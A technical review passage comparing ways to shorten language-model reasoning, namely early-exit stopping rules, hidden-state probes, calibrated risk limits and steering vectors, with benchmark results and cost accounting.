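Dynasor, DEER and EAT all try to end each chain at its own best point. They differ in the signal they watch.

Dynasor, the system built by Fu and colleagues, needs only the model's text. At a fixed interval, set between 32 and 320 tokens, it inserts a sentence written as if the model had suddenly found the answer, and records what the model writes next as a trial answer. It then deletes the trial answer and lets the model resume reasoning. It stops the reasoning once enough successive trial answers agree, ignoring any that contain a word such as "wait" or "hmm".

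On DeepSeek-distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Dynasor used 11–29% fewer tokens than a uniform token budget at the same accuracy, across AIME, AMC and MATH-500. On the full DeepSeek-R1 it saved 12% on AIME and 24% on AMC. (The paper's headline saving of up to 50% comes from procedures that sample many answers to each question, not from stopping a single chain.)

DEER, the method of Yang and colleagues, requests a trial answer only when the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought. It then averages the probability of the most likely token across all positions in the trial answer. If the average is above a threshold, DEER ends the reasoning and lets the model write its final answer. Otherwise, the model goes back and continues reasoning. For example, if the three tokens of a trial answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, the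 average is 0.88, so the model would continue reasoning under a threshold of 0.9.

Yang and colleagues first reported that DEER shortened the reasoning of four DeepSeek-distilled models by 31–43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In a later version with the same title, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 10 benchmarks and found that DEER shortened reasoning by 19–80%, with slightly smaller gains in accuracy.

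The early accuracy gains call for some caution because the unrestricted models in that comparison did unusually badly. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on MATH-500 with an average of 1,731 tokens. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 92.6% with 4,339 tokens, and Tan and colleagues got nearly the same result. A tight cap on output length in the original experiment would explain the difference. When Xia and colleagues ran DEER on this model, it saved 53% of tokens on MATH-500, but accuracy fell to 77.8%. On AIME 2024, it saved 28% of tokens and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

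DEER also depends on the model's confidence being informative. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For these models, DEER therefore stops the reasoning only if the model also writes the end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a variant that used only the marker was more accurate than one that used only the confidence score.

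EAT, short for "Entropy After Think", avoids writing out a trial answer. After each paragraph of reasoning, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, append the end-of-thinking marker (usually followed by "Final answer:") and look at the probabilities p of the possible next tokens. They compute the entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

which is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. They then update a running mean M and a running variance V:

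M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

With α = 0.2, the variance V mainly reflects the last five paragraphs. EAT stops the reasoning when V falls below a threshold, which indicates that the uncertainty has stopped changing. This usually happens when further reasoning no longer improves the answer.

Wang and colleagues report that EAT used 12–22% fewer tokens than static budgets on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without losing accuracy. They tuned both methods equally, with 40 thresholds for EAT and 40 lengths for the static budget. The saving is much larger than the one Dong and colleagues achieved over a static budget with a learned stopping rule. However, Dong and colleagues set a stricter condition on accuracy and used other models and tasks, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

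EAT's results on GPQA Diamond are less useful to an operator. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time, because on many of the others the variance never fell below the threshold and EAT used the whole budget. An operator can't remove those questions in advance. Adding a static budget is sensible here because it limits the tokens spent when an adaptive rule never stops the reasoning.

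### What a trial answer costs

Papers on early exit usually report the length of the final response, which can leave out much of the computation. If Dynasor requested a 16-token trial answer after every 32 tokens of reasoning, the trial answers would increase the number of generated tokens by half. Longer intervals add fewer tokens but stop the reasoning later. For programming, the trial answer may be a whole program, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the time spent generating it reduces DEER's savings. They propose generating the trial answer in parallel with the ongoing reasoning.

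Interruptions can also slow generation. Xia and colleagues found that DEER produced only about half as many tokens per second as ordinary generation on the same eight processors. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, DEER also halved the number of tokens, so the job would take about as long as before. With Qwen3-8B, it saved only 10% of tokens, so the job would take about 1.8 times as long. Both cases would look like savings if only tokens were counted, though a better implementation might narrow the speed gap.

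For customers who use a model through an API, resending the reasoning with each trial answer can cost more than stopping early saves. Suppose a chain would have run to 8,000 tokens, and a rule that checks every 500 tokens stops it at 4,000. The eight checks resend 18,000 tokens. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, this costs the same as 4,500 output tokens, more than the 4,000 the rule saved. Discounts for recently processed text reduce the cost of resending, but if the interval between checks is fixed, that cost still grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

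Each EAT check takes about as much computation as generating one more token. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a check took under 0.1 seconds even after 8,000 tokens of reasoning, while writing out a single trial answer took more than 50 times as long. On MATH-500, EAT performed about as well as a confidence score calculated over five answer tokens, so most of the trial answer may be unnecessary.

### When the reasoning continues anyway

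Inserting the end-of-thinking marker doesn't guarantee that the model stops thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, ran DEER and Dynasor on four models and looked for responses in which the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking marker. QwQ-32B did this in 34% of responses under DEER and 23% under Dynasor, averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen3-14B did it in less than 3%. It never happened in the cases they examined where a model had ended its reasoning by itself.

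In these responses, the text after the inserted marker was typically more than twice as long as in the others, and the extra text looked like reasoning, with words such as "Wait". With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, the affected DEER responses had a median of 4,674 tokens between the inserted marker and the last marker the model wrote. A study that counts only the tokens before the inserted marker would count all of these tokens as saved.

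Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by making the model pay more attention to the inserted marker while it wrote its answer. This changes the model's internals, so it is a small example of interpretability improving a black-box method. On the 99 affected MATH-500 questions, the intervention cut the average answer from 1,678 tokens to 777, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% because the continued reasoning had sometimes been useful. Small gains on the unaffected questions made up for the loss.

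### Settled but wrong

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Dynasor detects when an answer has converged, whether or not it is correct. Their proof that stopping is safe assumes that once the distribution of answers has stayed the same for long enough, it will never change. On a difficult question, an operator would want to know whether that assumption holds.

The raspberry example shows how this can fail. The model had counted two and was about to answer, so repeated trial answers at that point would probably have agreed, perhaps with high confidence. It found the mistake only when it reread the question. None of these signals can distinguish a correct answer from an error that the model hasn't yet corrected, so the rule may stop the chain before the correction. Requiring more agreement or higher confidence reduces this risk but saves less computation.

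The signals also suit some tasks much better than others. Checking whether two answers match is easy for numbers but harder for programs, because two working programs can differ in almost every line. Wang and colleagues warn that the first token after the marker may reveal little about a long answer such as a program. Most of the evidence for early exit comes from mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, whereas much commercial use involves code and agents.

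### What an internal method has to beat

Despite these failures, black-box methods are a demanding baseline because they need so little. None requires labelled hidden states. The stopping rules do need a threshold, which an operator can set using a modest collection of questions with known answers. The access they require varies:

| Method | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Concision prompt | Control of the prompt |
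| Static budget | A way to end the reasoning and still get an answer |
| Word ban | Control over the scores of individual tokens |
| Dynasor | The text of the reasoning and a way to branch off from it |
| DEER | The same, plus token probabilities |
| EAT | The text of the reasoning and next-token probabilities, which can come from a second model |

The second model makes EAT usable even when a company keeps its model's probabilities private. Wang and colleagues used a local 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning as it arrived and decide when to cut it off. This saved at least a minute on each of the three AIME questions they show. The method needs the full reasoning, which Claude 3.7 displayed, so it wouldn't work with a service that hides the chain of thought.

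A probe on hidden states therefore has to beat Dynasor and EAT as well as unrestricted reasoning. Dynasor can already detect from text that the answer has stopped changing, and EAT can detect confidence using roughly one token of compute per check. A probe could add the most by recognising when a settled answer is wrong or when a chain of reasoning is hopeless. Wang and colleagues themselves expect that a classifier trained on hidden states could outperform EAT, provided it generalises well to new questions.

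## Stopping early by reading hidden states

A model already computes its hidden states as it reasons, so a probe can check on the reasoning without interrupting it. A trial answer makes the model write extra tokens, and a probe that worked as well would save those tokens. Several groups report large savings from probes, but most did not compare them with the simplest alternatives.

### How a correctness probe works

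Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the answer a model has just reached is correct. They collected chains of thought on up to 1,000 training problems per dataset and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". A separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer stated in each chunk and marked it right or wrong. They merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. For each chunk, they kept a vector e, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token.

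The probe turns that vector into a probability:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂).

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. On MATH, 77% of the chunks from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model contained a correct answer, so a probe could look accurate by always predicting "correct". Zhang and colleagues reweighted the two kinds of error during training to prevent this. Their search over probe sizes often removed the middle layer, leaving a linear probe that computes one weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

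A useful probe has to rank answers well and give probabilities that match how often the answers are correct. The standard measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. Its probabilities on MATH were off by about 3 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to set a threshold as a probability.

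Once a chunk scores above the threshold, its answer becomes the final answer. On MATH-500, a threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues compared probe-based stopping with stopping every chain after the same number of chunks. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe scored 87.4%, against roughly 82.5% for the fixed rule at a similar length. The probe can evidently tell finished chains from unfinished ones. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test it against a static token budget or any rule based on trial answers, and they ran early exit with only one model on one dataset.

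They report how well the probe carries over to harder problems, but not how much it saves on them. A probe trained on MATH still ranked answers fairly well on AIME, with an AUC of 0.76. But its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.85 would no longer have meant an 85% chance of being right.

Later tests of the same kind of probe were less favourable. *NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with a threshold of 0.85. The probe halved the response length from 3,743 tokens to 1,855, but accuracy fell from 92.2% to 82.0%, little better than the 80.9% the model got by skipping its reasoning entirely. *NEAT* tested only one threshold, and a stricter one would presumably have lost less accuracy, but the threshold that was safe for the model tested earlier was not safe for this one.

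Tan and colleagues used the probe for the harder task of deciding in advance whether the model could skip reasoning. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, this cut tokens from 4,100 to 3,950 and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Two rules that used the probabilities of a trial answer saved slightly more tokens and lost less accuracy.

### Reading the answer from the hidden states

A probe can also predict the answer itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They mainly wanted to know whether written reasoning reveals what a model has already settled on, which matters for oversight.

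They used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. They trained it on reasoning chains cut off at random points, from a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Once the probability of the leading option passes a threshold, the system stops and uses that option as the answer, so the model doesn't have to write one.

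DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its MMLU performance with 68% fewer tokens at a threshold of 95%. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it also kept 97% of its performance, with 50% fewer tokens at a threshold of 80%. The paper's abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% and 30%. The 97% is relative to the original score, so a model that scored 90% with full reasoning would drop to 87.3%.

Boppana and colleagues did not compare the probe's savings with those of any other stopping rule, and some of their results suggest that simpler rules would also have done well. They requested trial answers at the same points in the chain to see which answer the model had reached. On MMLU, both the trial answers and the probe predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. When the two disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's chains, the trial answer was right more often. A short static budget,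 or no reasoning at all, might therefore have saved most of the same tokens.

GPQA Diamond is a more interesting test because answers to its questions usually emerged gradually during reasoning. The probe, trained on MMLU and not retrained for GPQA, predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice 68% of the time on average over the chain, compared with 88% on MMLU. For GPT-OSS-120B, it averaged 51% and was overconfident. Saving half of the tokens on such questions would be valuable if a static budget couldn't do the same, but this experiment doesn't show whether it could.

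The design also depends on a short list of answer options. If the answer is a number or a program, a probe can still signal when to stop, but the model must then write the answer itself.

### Signals from a draft model and from neurons

Many operators already speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once instead of generating them one by one. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds three outputs to the draft model. These use the draft model's hidden states to predict how confident the large model is, how far its reasoning has progressed, and how many useful tokens remain.

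To create training examples, the Tencent team ended each recorded reasoning chain after every paragraph in turn and looked for the earliest point at which the model still gave its original answer. When running, SpecExit averages each of the three predictions over recent steps and ends the reasoning at a paragraph break once all three averages pass their thresholds. The stopping signal takes almost no extra computation because the draft model is already running.

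With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the savings shrank as the tasks got harder:

| Benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| MATH-500 | 29% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 22% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| AIME | 9% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The headline saving of 66% comes from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K. That model also saved 63% on AIME, so the decline with difficulty isn't universal. The AIME accuracies need some caution because the set has only 30 problems and the result depended heavily on how SpecExit averaged its predictions. Five versions scored between 60% and 90%, and SpecExit uses the one that scored 90%.

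Yang and colleagues also measured time, using speculative decoding without early exit as the baseline. SpecExit was up to 2.5 times as fast on GSM8K. With the Qwen model, it was 7% faster on MATH-500 but 10% slower on AIME. DEER, which relies on trial answers, cut the Qwen model's GSM8K output by 32% but took 48% longer than ordinary generation. They did not compare SpecExit with a static budget. Tencent has published the code in its AngelSlim repository, and the team implemented the method in vLLM, a widely used engine for serving models, so an operator could try it without building it from scratch.

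NEAT relies more than the other methods here on analyzing the model's mechanism. It reads individual neurons, units within each layer that add fixed vectors to the hidden state when they activate. Liu and colleagues used only 20 problems, without correctness labels, to look for neurons that help end the reasoning. They calculated how much each neuron raised the log probability of the end-of-thinking marker at the point where the model stopped thinking. They kept neurons that ranked near the top in at least 60% of the problems and were active mainly late in the chain.

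During generation, NEAT compares the activity of these neurons with their average pattern at the end of reasoning. If the match is strong, it ends the reasoning. If the match is weaker, it temporarily bans words such as "Wait", which discourages new detours but lets the model continue. The choice of neurons seems to matter. On MATH-500, the selected neurons kept accuracy at 92.2%, whereas an equal number of the most active neurons gave 88.8% and random ones 77.8%. But those two alternatives also stopped the model earlier, so part of the difference may come from the thresholds rather than the choice of neurons.

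Across six models, NEAT saved an average of 22–28% of tokens with little change in accuracy. It still saved 17–24% on AIME 2024, a harder benchmark, with the four larger models. CGRS, its closest competitor, is a black-box method that bans similar words when the model's confidence in a trial answer is high. CGRS saved more tokens than NEAT on two of those four models and fewer on the other two, with similar accuracy.

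The two methods differed in speed. On AIME, NEAT answered 21–23% faster than unrestricted Qwen3 models, while CGRS was 41–63% slower. Looking inside the model gave a faster signal here, but not a clearly better one. The speed advantage may also depend on the implementation. Dong and colleagues requested trial answers in vLLM, the engine that the NEAT team also used, and the average time per generated token rose by at most 4%, even when vLLM had to reprocess the reasoning for every request.

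### A common test for all the rules

None of these experiments compares a hidden-state rule with both a well-tuned static budget and a good rule based on trial answers. Dong and colleagues made that comparison, but only for one model and two tasks. It was part of a larger study that compared static budgets with learned rules on 15 model-benchmark pairs, drawn from four models and five benchmarks.

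They allowed each method a lost-correct risk of at most 5%, meaning that stopping early could cost it the right answer on no more than 5% of all questions. It isn't enough to pick a rule that lost fewer than 5% of the questions in a trial run, since among dozens of candidates some will look safe by luck. They therefore put each candidate through a statistical test. If a candidate loses k of n calibration questions, the test computes the chance of so few losses from a rule whose true risk is 5%:

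Pr[Bin(n, 0.05) ≤ k].

Here Bin(n, 0.05) is the number of losses in n questions if each has a 5% chance of being lost. The candidate passes if the result is no more than 0.05. A rule with no losses needs at least 59 questions to pass, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The operator tests the candidates of each kind from most cautious to most aggressive, stopping when one fails, and then uses whichever passing candidate needs the least compute. This gives 95% confidence that the risk is within the target if future questions resemble the calibration set.

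The trial-answer rule checks the model at up to 14 points, from the start of the chain to 12,288 tokens. It uses a simple classifier with eight features, including the probability of the trial answer, whether that answer has changed, how many tokens the model has used, and how often it has written words like "wait". The hidden-state rule uses the same checkpoints but reads the hidden state of the latest token, and the model gives a trial answer only when the rule stops the chain.

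The accounting covers both the tokens the model writes and the text that the system has to process again. Suppose a rule stops at checkpoint j, after B_j reasoning tokens, and the trial answer at checkpoint k takes ℓ_k tokens. The cost is

c = B_j + Σ ℓ_k + p(R_trial + R_resume).

R_trial is the amount of text the system re-sends to request trial answers, and R_resume is the amount it re-sends to continue reasoning afterwards. p is the price of a re-sent token relative to a newly generated one. It is 0 if the serving engine can branch from reasoning it holds in memory, about 0.025 with a discounted cache, and about 0.25 with an ordinary API.

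The question about Allen's age shows how much p matters. Full reasoning plus the answer took 1,065 tokens. A rule that requested a trial answer at every checkpoint and stopped after 768 reasoning tokens would generate 796 tokens in total. If p is 0.25, re-sending the reasoning (not counting the question) adds the equivalent of 832 more, for a total of 1,628, which is more than finishing would use. A hidden-state rule that stopped at the same point would need only one trial answer and would use the equivalent of about 965 tokens.

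### What the learned rules added

With p at 0, the trial-answer rule saved slightly more than the static budget on average (22.7% against 20.5%), but the difference varied widely by model and benchmark. With the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, the rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the budget. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less for all four models.

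Dong and colleagues trace the reversal to questions that the model gets wrong even with full reasoning. With Qwen3, such questions made up 18–41% of MMLU-Pro but only 3–8% of the mathematics sets. Stopping early can't reduce accuracy on these questions. A static budget cuts off all long chains, including the ones for these questions, whereas the trial-answer rule often kept those chains running because their answers never looked settled.

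This is a problem for correctness probes too. If a probe classifies the current answer as probably wrong, the system lets the model continue, even when further reasoning won't correct the answer. Dong and colleagues instead trained their classifier on a label that counts stopping as safe if the current answer is right or if the answer after full reasoning would also be wrong. When they switched to the plain correctness label, the trial-answer rule saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less on the Qwen3 mathematics tasks. On MMLU-Pro it fell 11.3 to 22.6 points behind the static budget. The safe-stopping label wasn't better everywhere, but a probe of current correctness alone seems to miss much of the possible saving.

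Rules based on a single signal did worse still. Four such rules, based on the confidence, entropy or stability of trial answers or on a sudden rise in confidence, together saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 pairings. They were simplified versions, not the original systems, so the result can't be used to rank DEER or EAT. It does show that a strict limit on lost questions is hard to meet when a model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer.

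The ranking of the two main methods also depends on the permitted risk and on which chains are sampled. In 8 of the 15 pairings, the better method changed at least once as the permitted risk rose from 5% to 20%. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, generating new chains alone moved the trial-answer rule from 5.2 points behind the budget to 3.4 points ahead.

### The hidden-state rule

The hidden-state comparison used Qwen3-8B, again with a 5% limit on lost questions. The table shows the savings when the engine can branch from stored reasoning (p = 0) and when re-sent text counts a quarter as much as generated text (p = 0.25).

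| | MATH-500, p = 0 | MMLU-Pro, p = 0 | MATH-500, p = 0.25 | MMLU-Pro, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static budget | 13.7% | 31.1% | 7.1% | 22.5% |
| Trial-answer rule | 25.2% | 26.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden-state rule | 14.1% | 18.9% | 9.5% | 14.7% |

On MATH-500 with p = 0, the hidden-state rule saved 0.4 percentage points more than the static budget, and the trial-answer rule saved 11.1 points more than the hidden-state rule. On MMLU-Pro, the hidden-state rule came last.

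When Dong and colleagues repeated the test with 50 random divisions of the questions, the increment on MATH-500 ranged from −11.5 to +8.3 points. The hidden-state rule's gap to the budget on MMLU-Pro was also positive in some divisions and negative in others, as was its gap to the trial-answer rule on both tasks. The results therefore don't prove that hidden states are worse, but they show no sign of a large gain either.

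The immediate cause is that this probe did not reliably distinguish safe stopping points from unsafe ones, with an AUC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. A probe this weak needs a very cautious threshold to stay within the 5% limit, so it misses many chances to stop.

The hidden-state rule looks better when re-sent text is expensive. The trial-answer rule then saves nothing, because it makes requests so often that every safe threshold costs more than full reasoning. Checking less often helps, but on MATH-500 even a schedule with two checks did worse than the static budget once p exceeded about 0.19, while the hidden-state rule beat that budget by 2.4 points.

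Few operators face the conditions that produce the best result for hidden states, however. API customers pay to re-send text but can't read hidden states. A company that hosts the model can read them, but for it p = 0.25 represents the work of processing old text again. That value greatly overstates the work, since the measured increase in time per token is 4%.

### Why a stronger probe might do better

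Dong and colleagues note that they tested only one linear classifier, on one model and two tasks, and that a better way of reading hidden states might save more. Small changes to their classifier didn't help much. Using other layers or adding the token count gave savings of 12.6–16.6% on MATH-500 and 18.0–22.0% on MMLU-Pro. Saving much more would probably require a different kind of probe.

An attention probe is the obvious candidate for reading a model's answer from its hidden states. When Boppana and colleagues trained attention and linear probes on DeepSeek-R1's hidden states, the attention probe correctly predicted the final choice 88.0% of the time and the linear probe only 31.9%, close to guessing among four options. The linear probe did worse because it used only one token, while the information was spread over many. An attention probe trained on random labels also did little better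 than guessing, which suggests that the successful probe was decoding the model's answer rather than computing its own.

The timing of the reading may also matter. Dong and colleagues read the hidden state after fixed numbers of tokens, regardless of where the model was in its argument. Zhang and colleagues read it at the end of a chunk, just after the model had stated an answer. In a separate test, they tried to predict from earlier points in the chunk whether the coming answer would be right. Their predictions were about 69% accurate halfway through the chunk and 79% accurate at the end. Much of the useful information appears only as the model finishes a line of thought, so checking at fixed intervals will often miss it.

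Probes also seem to work better on larger models. Attention probes predicted the final MMLU choice 55% of the time on DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% on the one with 32 billion, and 88% on the full DeepSeek-R1. The one direct comparison used Qwen3-8B, which is at the small end of this range, so it may understate what probes could do on the models that companies sell.

A better probe might not beat trial answers by much, though. To write a trial answer, the model runs all of its layers over everything it has computed so far. The trial answer is, in effect, a readout of the hidden states by the whole model rather than by a small classifier. The trial-answer rule could also improve, since it is only a simple classifier with eight features. The most promising design may combine trial answers with hidden states, which Dong and colleagues didn't test.

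Several other methods use hidden states to decide when to stop. TERMINATOR trains a classifier to predict where the final answer first appears in the chain. Thought Calibration sets a probe's threshold with the same family of statistical tests that Dong and colleagues use, so it can limit the risk of stopping too early. Conformal Thinking chooses among a probe, answer confidence, entropy and the token count. It can also give up on questions that the model is unlikely to solve, where correctness probes are weak. Conformal Thinking found that no single signal was the most efficient at every level of risk, which fits the mixed results above.

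A stronger probe would still need recalibration whenever the questions change. When Dong and colleagues applied rules calibrated on one benchmark to another without adjusting them, both the static budgets and the trial-answer rules exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, rules calibrated on GSM8K lost more than a fifth of the questions on MATH-500. Recalibrating on fresh questions brought the average risk back within the limit in every case. Dong and colleagues didn't run this test on the hidden-state rule, but the AIME results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that probes have the same problem.

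### Against a model trained to skip reasoning

Dong and colleagues also compared their stopping rules with AdaptThink-7B, a model trained to skip the reasoning on simpler questions. They applied the rules to the original DeepSeek model, which had not yet had that training. The table shows the saving in total generated tokens. Its last column gives the result for the static budget or the trial-answer rule, whichever was better.

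| | AdaptThink-7B | Best stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4% | 19.6% (trial answers) |
| MATH-500 | 56.3% | 24.9% (static budget) |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 28.5% (static budget) |

On the two mathematics sets, training saved roughly twice as much and gave more accurate answers. AdaptThink scored 89.9% on MATH-500, above the original model's 89.0%, while the static budget reduced accuracy to 86.8%.

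The order was reversed on MMLU-Pro, where AdaptThink saved less and gave wrong answers to 9.5% of all questions that the original model had answered correctly. Its overall accuracy fell by only one point because it also corrected almost as many of the original model's mistakes. Perhaps training a model to skip reasoning in mathematics carries over poorly to other subjects. A stopping rule can at least be recalibrated for a new subject without retraining the model, and it comes with a limit on the share of correct answers lost.

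This comparison did not include a hidden-state rule. On Qwen3-8B, the hidden-state rule only matched the static budget on MATH-500, and AdaptThink beat the static budget on that benchmark by 31 points. A probe would have to improve enormously to replace training like AdaptThink's, so it is most likely to help when combined with such training.

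## Steering hidden states towards shorter reasoning

Steering changes the chain of thought as the model writes it, so that fewer paragraphs express doubt about earlier steps, whereas early exit only cuts the chain short. Steering needs no stopping rule or trial answers, and adding a vector to the hidden states takes almost no computation. However, the operator must be able to change those states while the model runs.

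### Subtracting one average from another

Most steering vectors are the difference between two averages. Researchers sort the model's hidden states into a set S from verbose or reflective steps ("Wait, let me check that") and a set T from ordinary ones. They often read the state at the blank line between two paragraphs, where the model has finished one step and is about to choose the next. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, give the general recipe:

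v = (average of the states in T) − (average of the states in S)

x′ = x + γv

Here x is a hidden state during generation, x′ is the state after steering, and γ sets the strength. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (4, 1) before ordinary steps and (2, 5) before reflective ones. Then v is (2, −4), and with γ = 0.5 steering adds (1, −2) to every state, so (3, 4) becomes (4, 2).

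Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this recipe to study reasoning, not to save tokens. They collected chains of thought on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences in which the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or added knowledge. The vector for each behaviour was the average state in and just before its labelled sentences, minus the average state over all the data. They estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities, and steered at a layer where the effect was large.

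On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector had the same effect on how often they expressed uncertainty. This held for three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is good evidence that these behaviours can be adjusted by changing hidden states. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared in chains capped at 1,000 tokens, but not how the change affected accuracy or cost.

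### Vectors built to save tokens

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a steering vector to reduce overthinking. The researchers ran each model on 1,000 training problems from MATH and split its chains of thought into paragraphs at the blank lines. They used keywords such as "Alternatively" to find paragraphs that checked earlier work or switched to a new approach, and counted the rest as execution. The steering vector is the average hidden state for execution paragraphs minus the average for the other two kinds. SEAL adds this vector to the model's hidden state at every paragraph break.

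On MATH-500, SEAL cut the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output by 21% and raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.4%. The main tables compare SEAL only with a softer version of the word ban that lowers the scores of words like "wait". This penalty cut output by 17% and reached 87.4% accuracy, so looking inside the model cut output by about 4 percentage points more and added about 2 points of accuracy. On QwQ-32B-Preview, SEAL cut output by 19% and the penalty cut it by 7%.

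The accuracy gains look less reliable than the token savings. SEAL's largest gain on the full MATH-500 set, 11 points, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that scored only 67.0% without steering. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) reports that the same model scored 82.1% without SEAL and 82.4% with it, while SEAL still saved 23% of tokens. Chen and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, which can trap a small model in loops. Much of SEAL's accuracy gain probably came from breaking those loops.

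Keywords are also a crude way to find reflection. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) took 541 points where keywords had marked a reflective step and generated ten new continuations from each. On average, only 17% of the continuations reflected again, and they classed 93.3% of the points as unstable. They kept only points where at least 80% of continuations reflected, and also removed directions that encoded the subject of the question. With the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their method scored 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 73.4% for SEAL, and gave slightly shorter answers. But they capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain may come from more answers finishing within the limit.

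Activation-Steered Compression (ASC) builds its steering vector from paired solutions instead of keywords. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) paired the model's own verbose solutions to 50 questions with terse, mostly symbolic ones by GPT-4o. They fed both versions to the model and averaged the differences between its hidden states at the last token of each. ASC adds the resulting vector at every token, not only at paragraph breaks. A vector built on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH-500 as one built on MATH-500 itself, which suggests that verbosity has much the same direction in both datasets.

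The benefit ASC adds to a prompt varies widely. The table shows the tokens saved by ASC and by Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for only a few words per step. Accuracy stayed within one point of the unsteered model's throughout.

| Model and benchmark | Chain of Draft | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | 49% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 54% | 61% |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B, GSM8K | 65% | 67% |
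| DeepSeek Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 15% | 34% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 25% | 51% |

ASC's headline saving of 67% is the one on GSM8K with the Llama model, where the prompt did nearly as well.

Azizi and colleagues also propose a formula for the strength, to spare operators a search. They limit the KL divergence, a measure of how far steering moves the next-token probabilities, to ε = 0.001. If a is the amount by which the model's output scores change per unit of push, the largest allowed strength is roughly

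γ = 2√ε / a.

This tight limit lets the push change the odds between any two next tokens by at most about 9% at a typical state. Small pushes at every token can add up, and Azizi and colleagues found that the formula's value for the 7-billion-parameter model was close to the point where accuracy began to fall. But *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with newly made pairs, the calibrated strength changed neither length nor accuracy on any dataset, so an operator may still have to search for the right strength.

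### Fitting the push to the state

Several newer methods no longer apply the same steering to every hidden state. Manifold Steering (2025) makes the smallest change to that approach. According to Yue and colleagues, it is based on the finding that overthinking occupies only a few dimensions of the hidden states, so it projects the steering onto those dimensions to remove noise. Li and colleagues add that the steering strength can depend on the current state.

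*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Manifold Steering on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On MATH-500, the steered model used 43% fewer tokens than the unsteered model but scored 88.4%, compared with 92.0%. On GSM8K, it used 64% fewer tokens and scored 3 points lower. The table is missing some results for Manifold Steering that it includes for the other methods, so these figures may come from an earlier paper with a different baseline, and the drops in score may not be exact.

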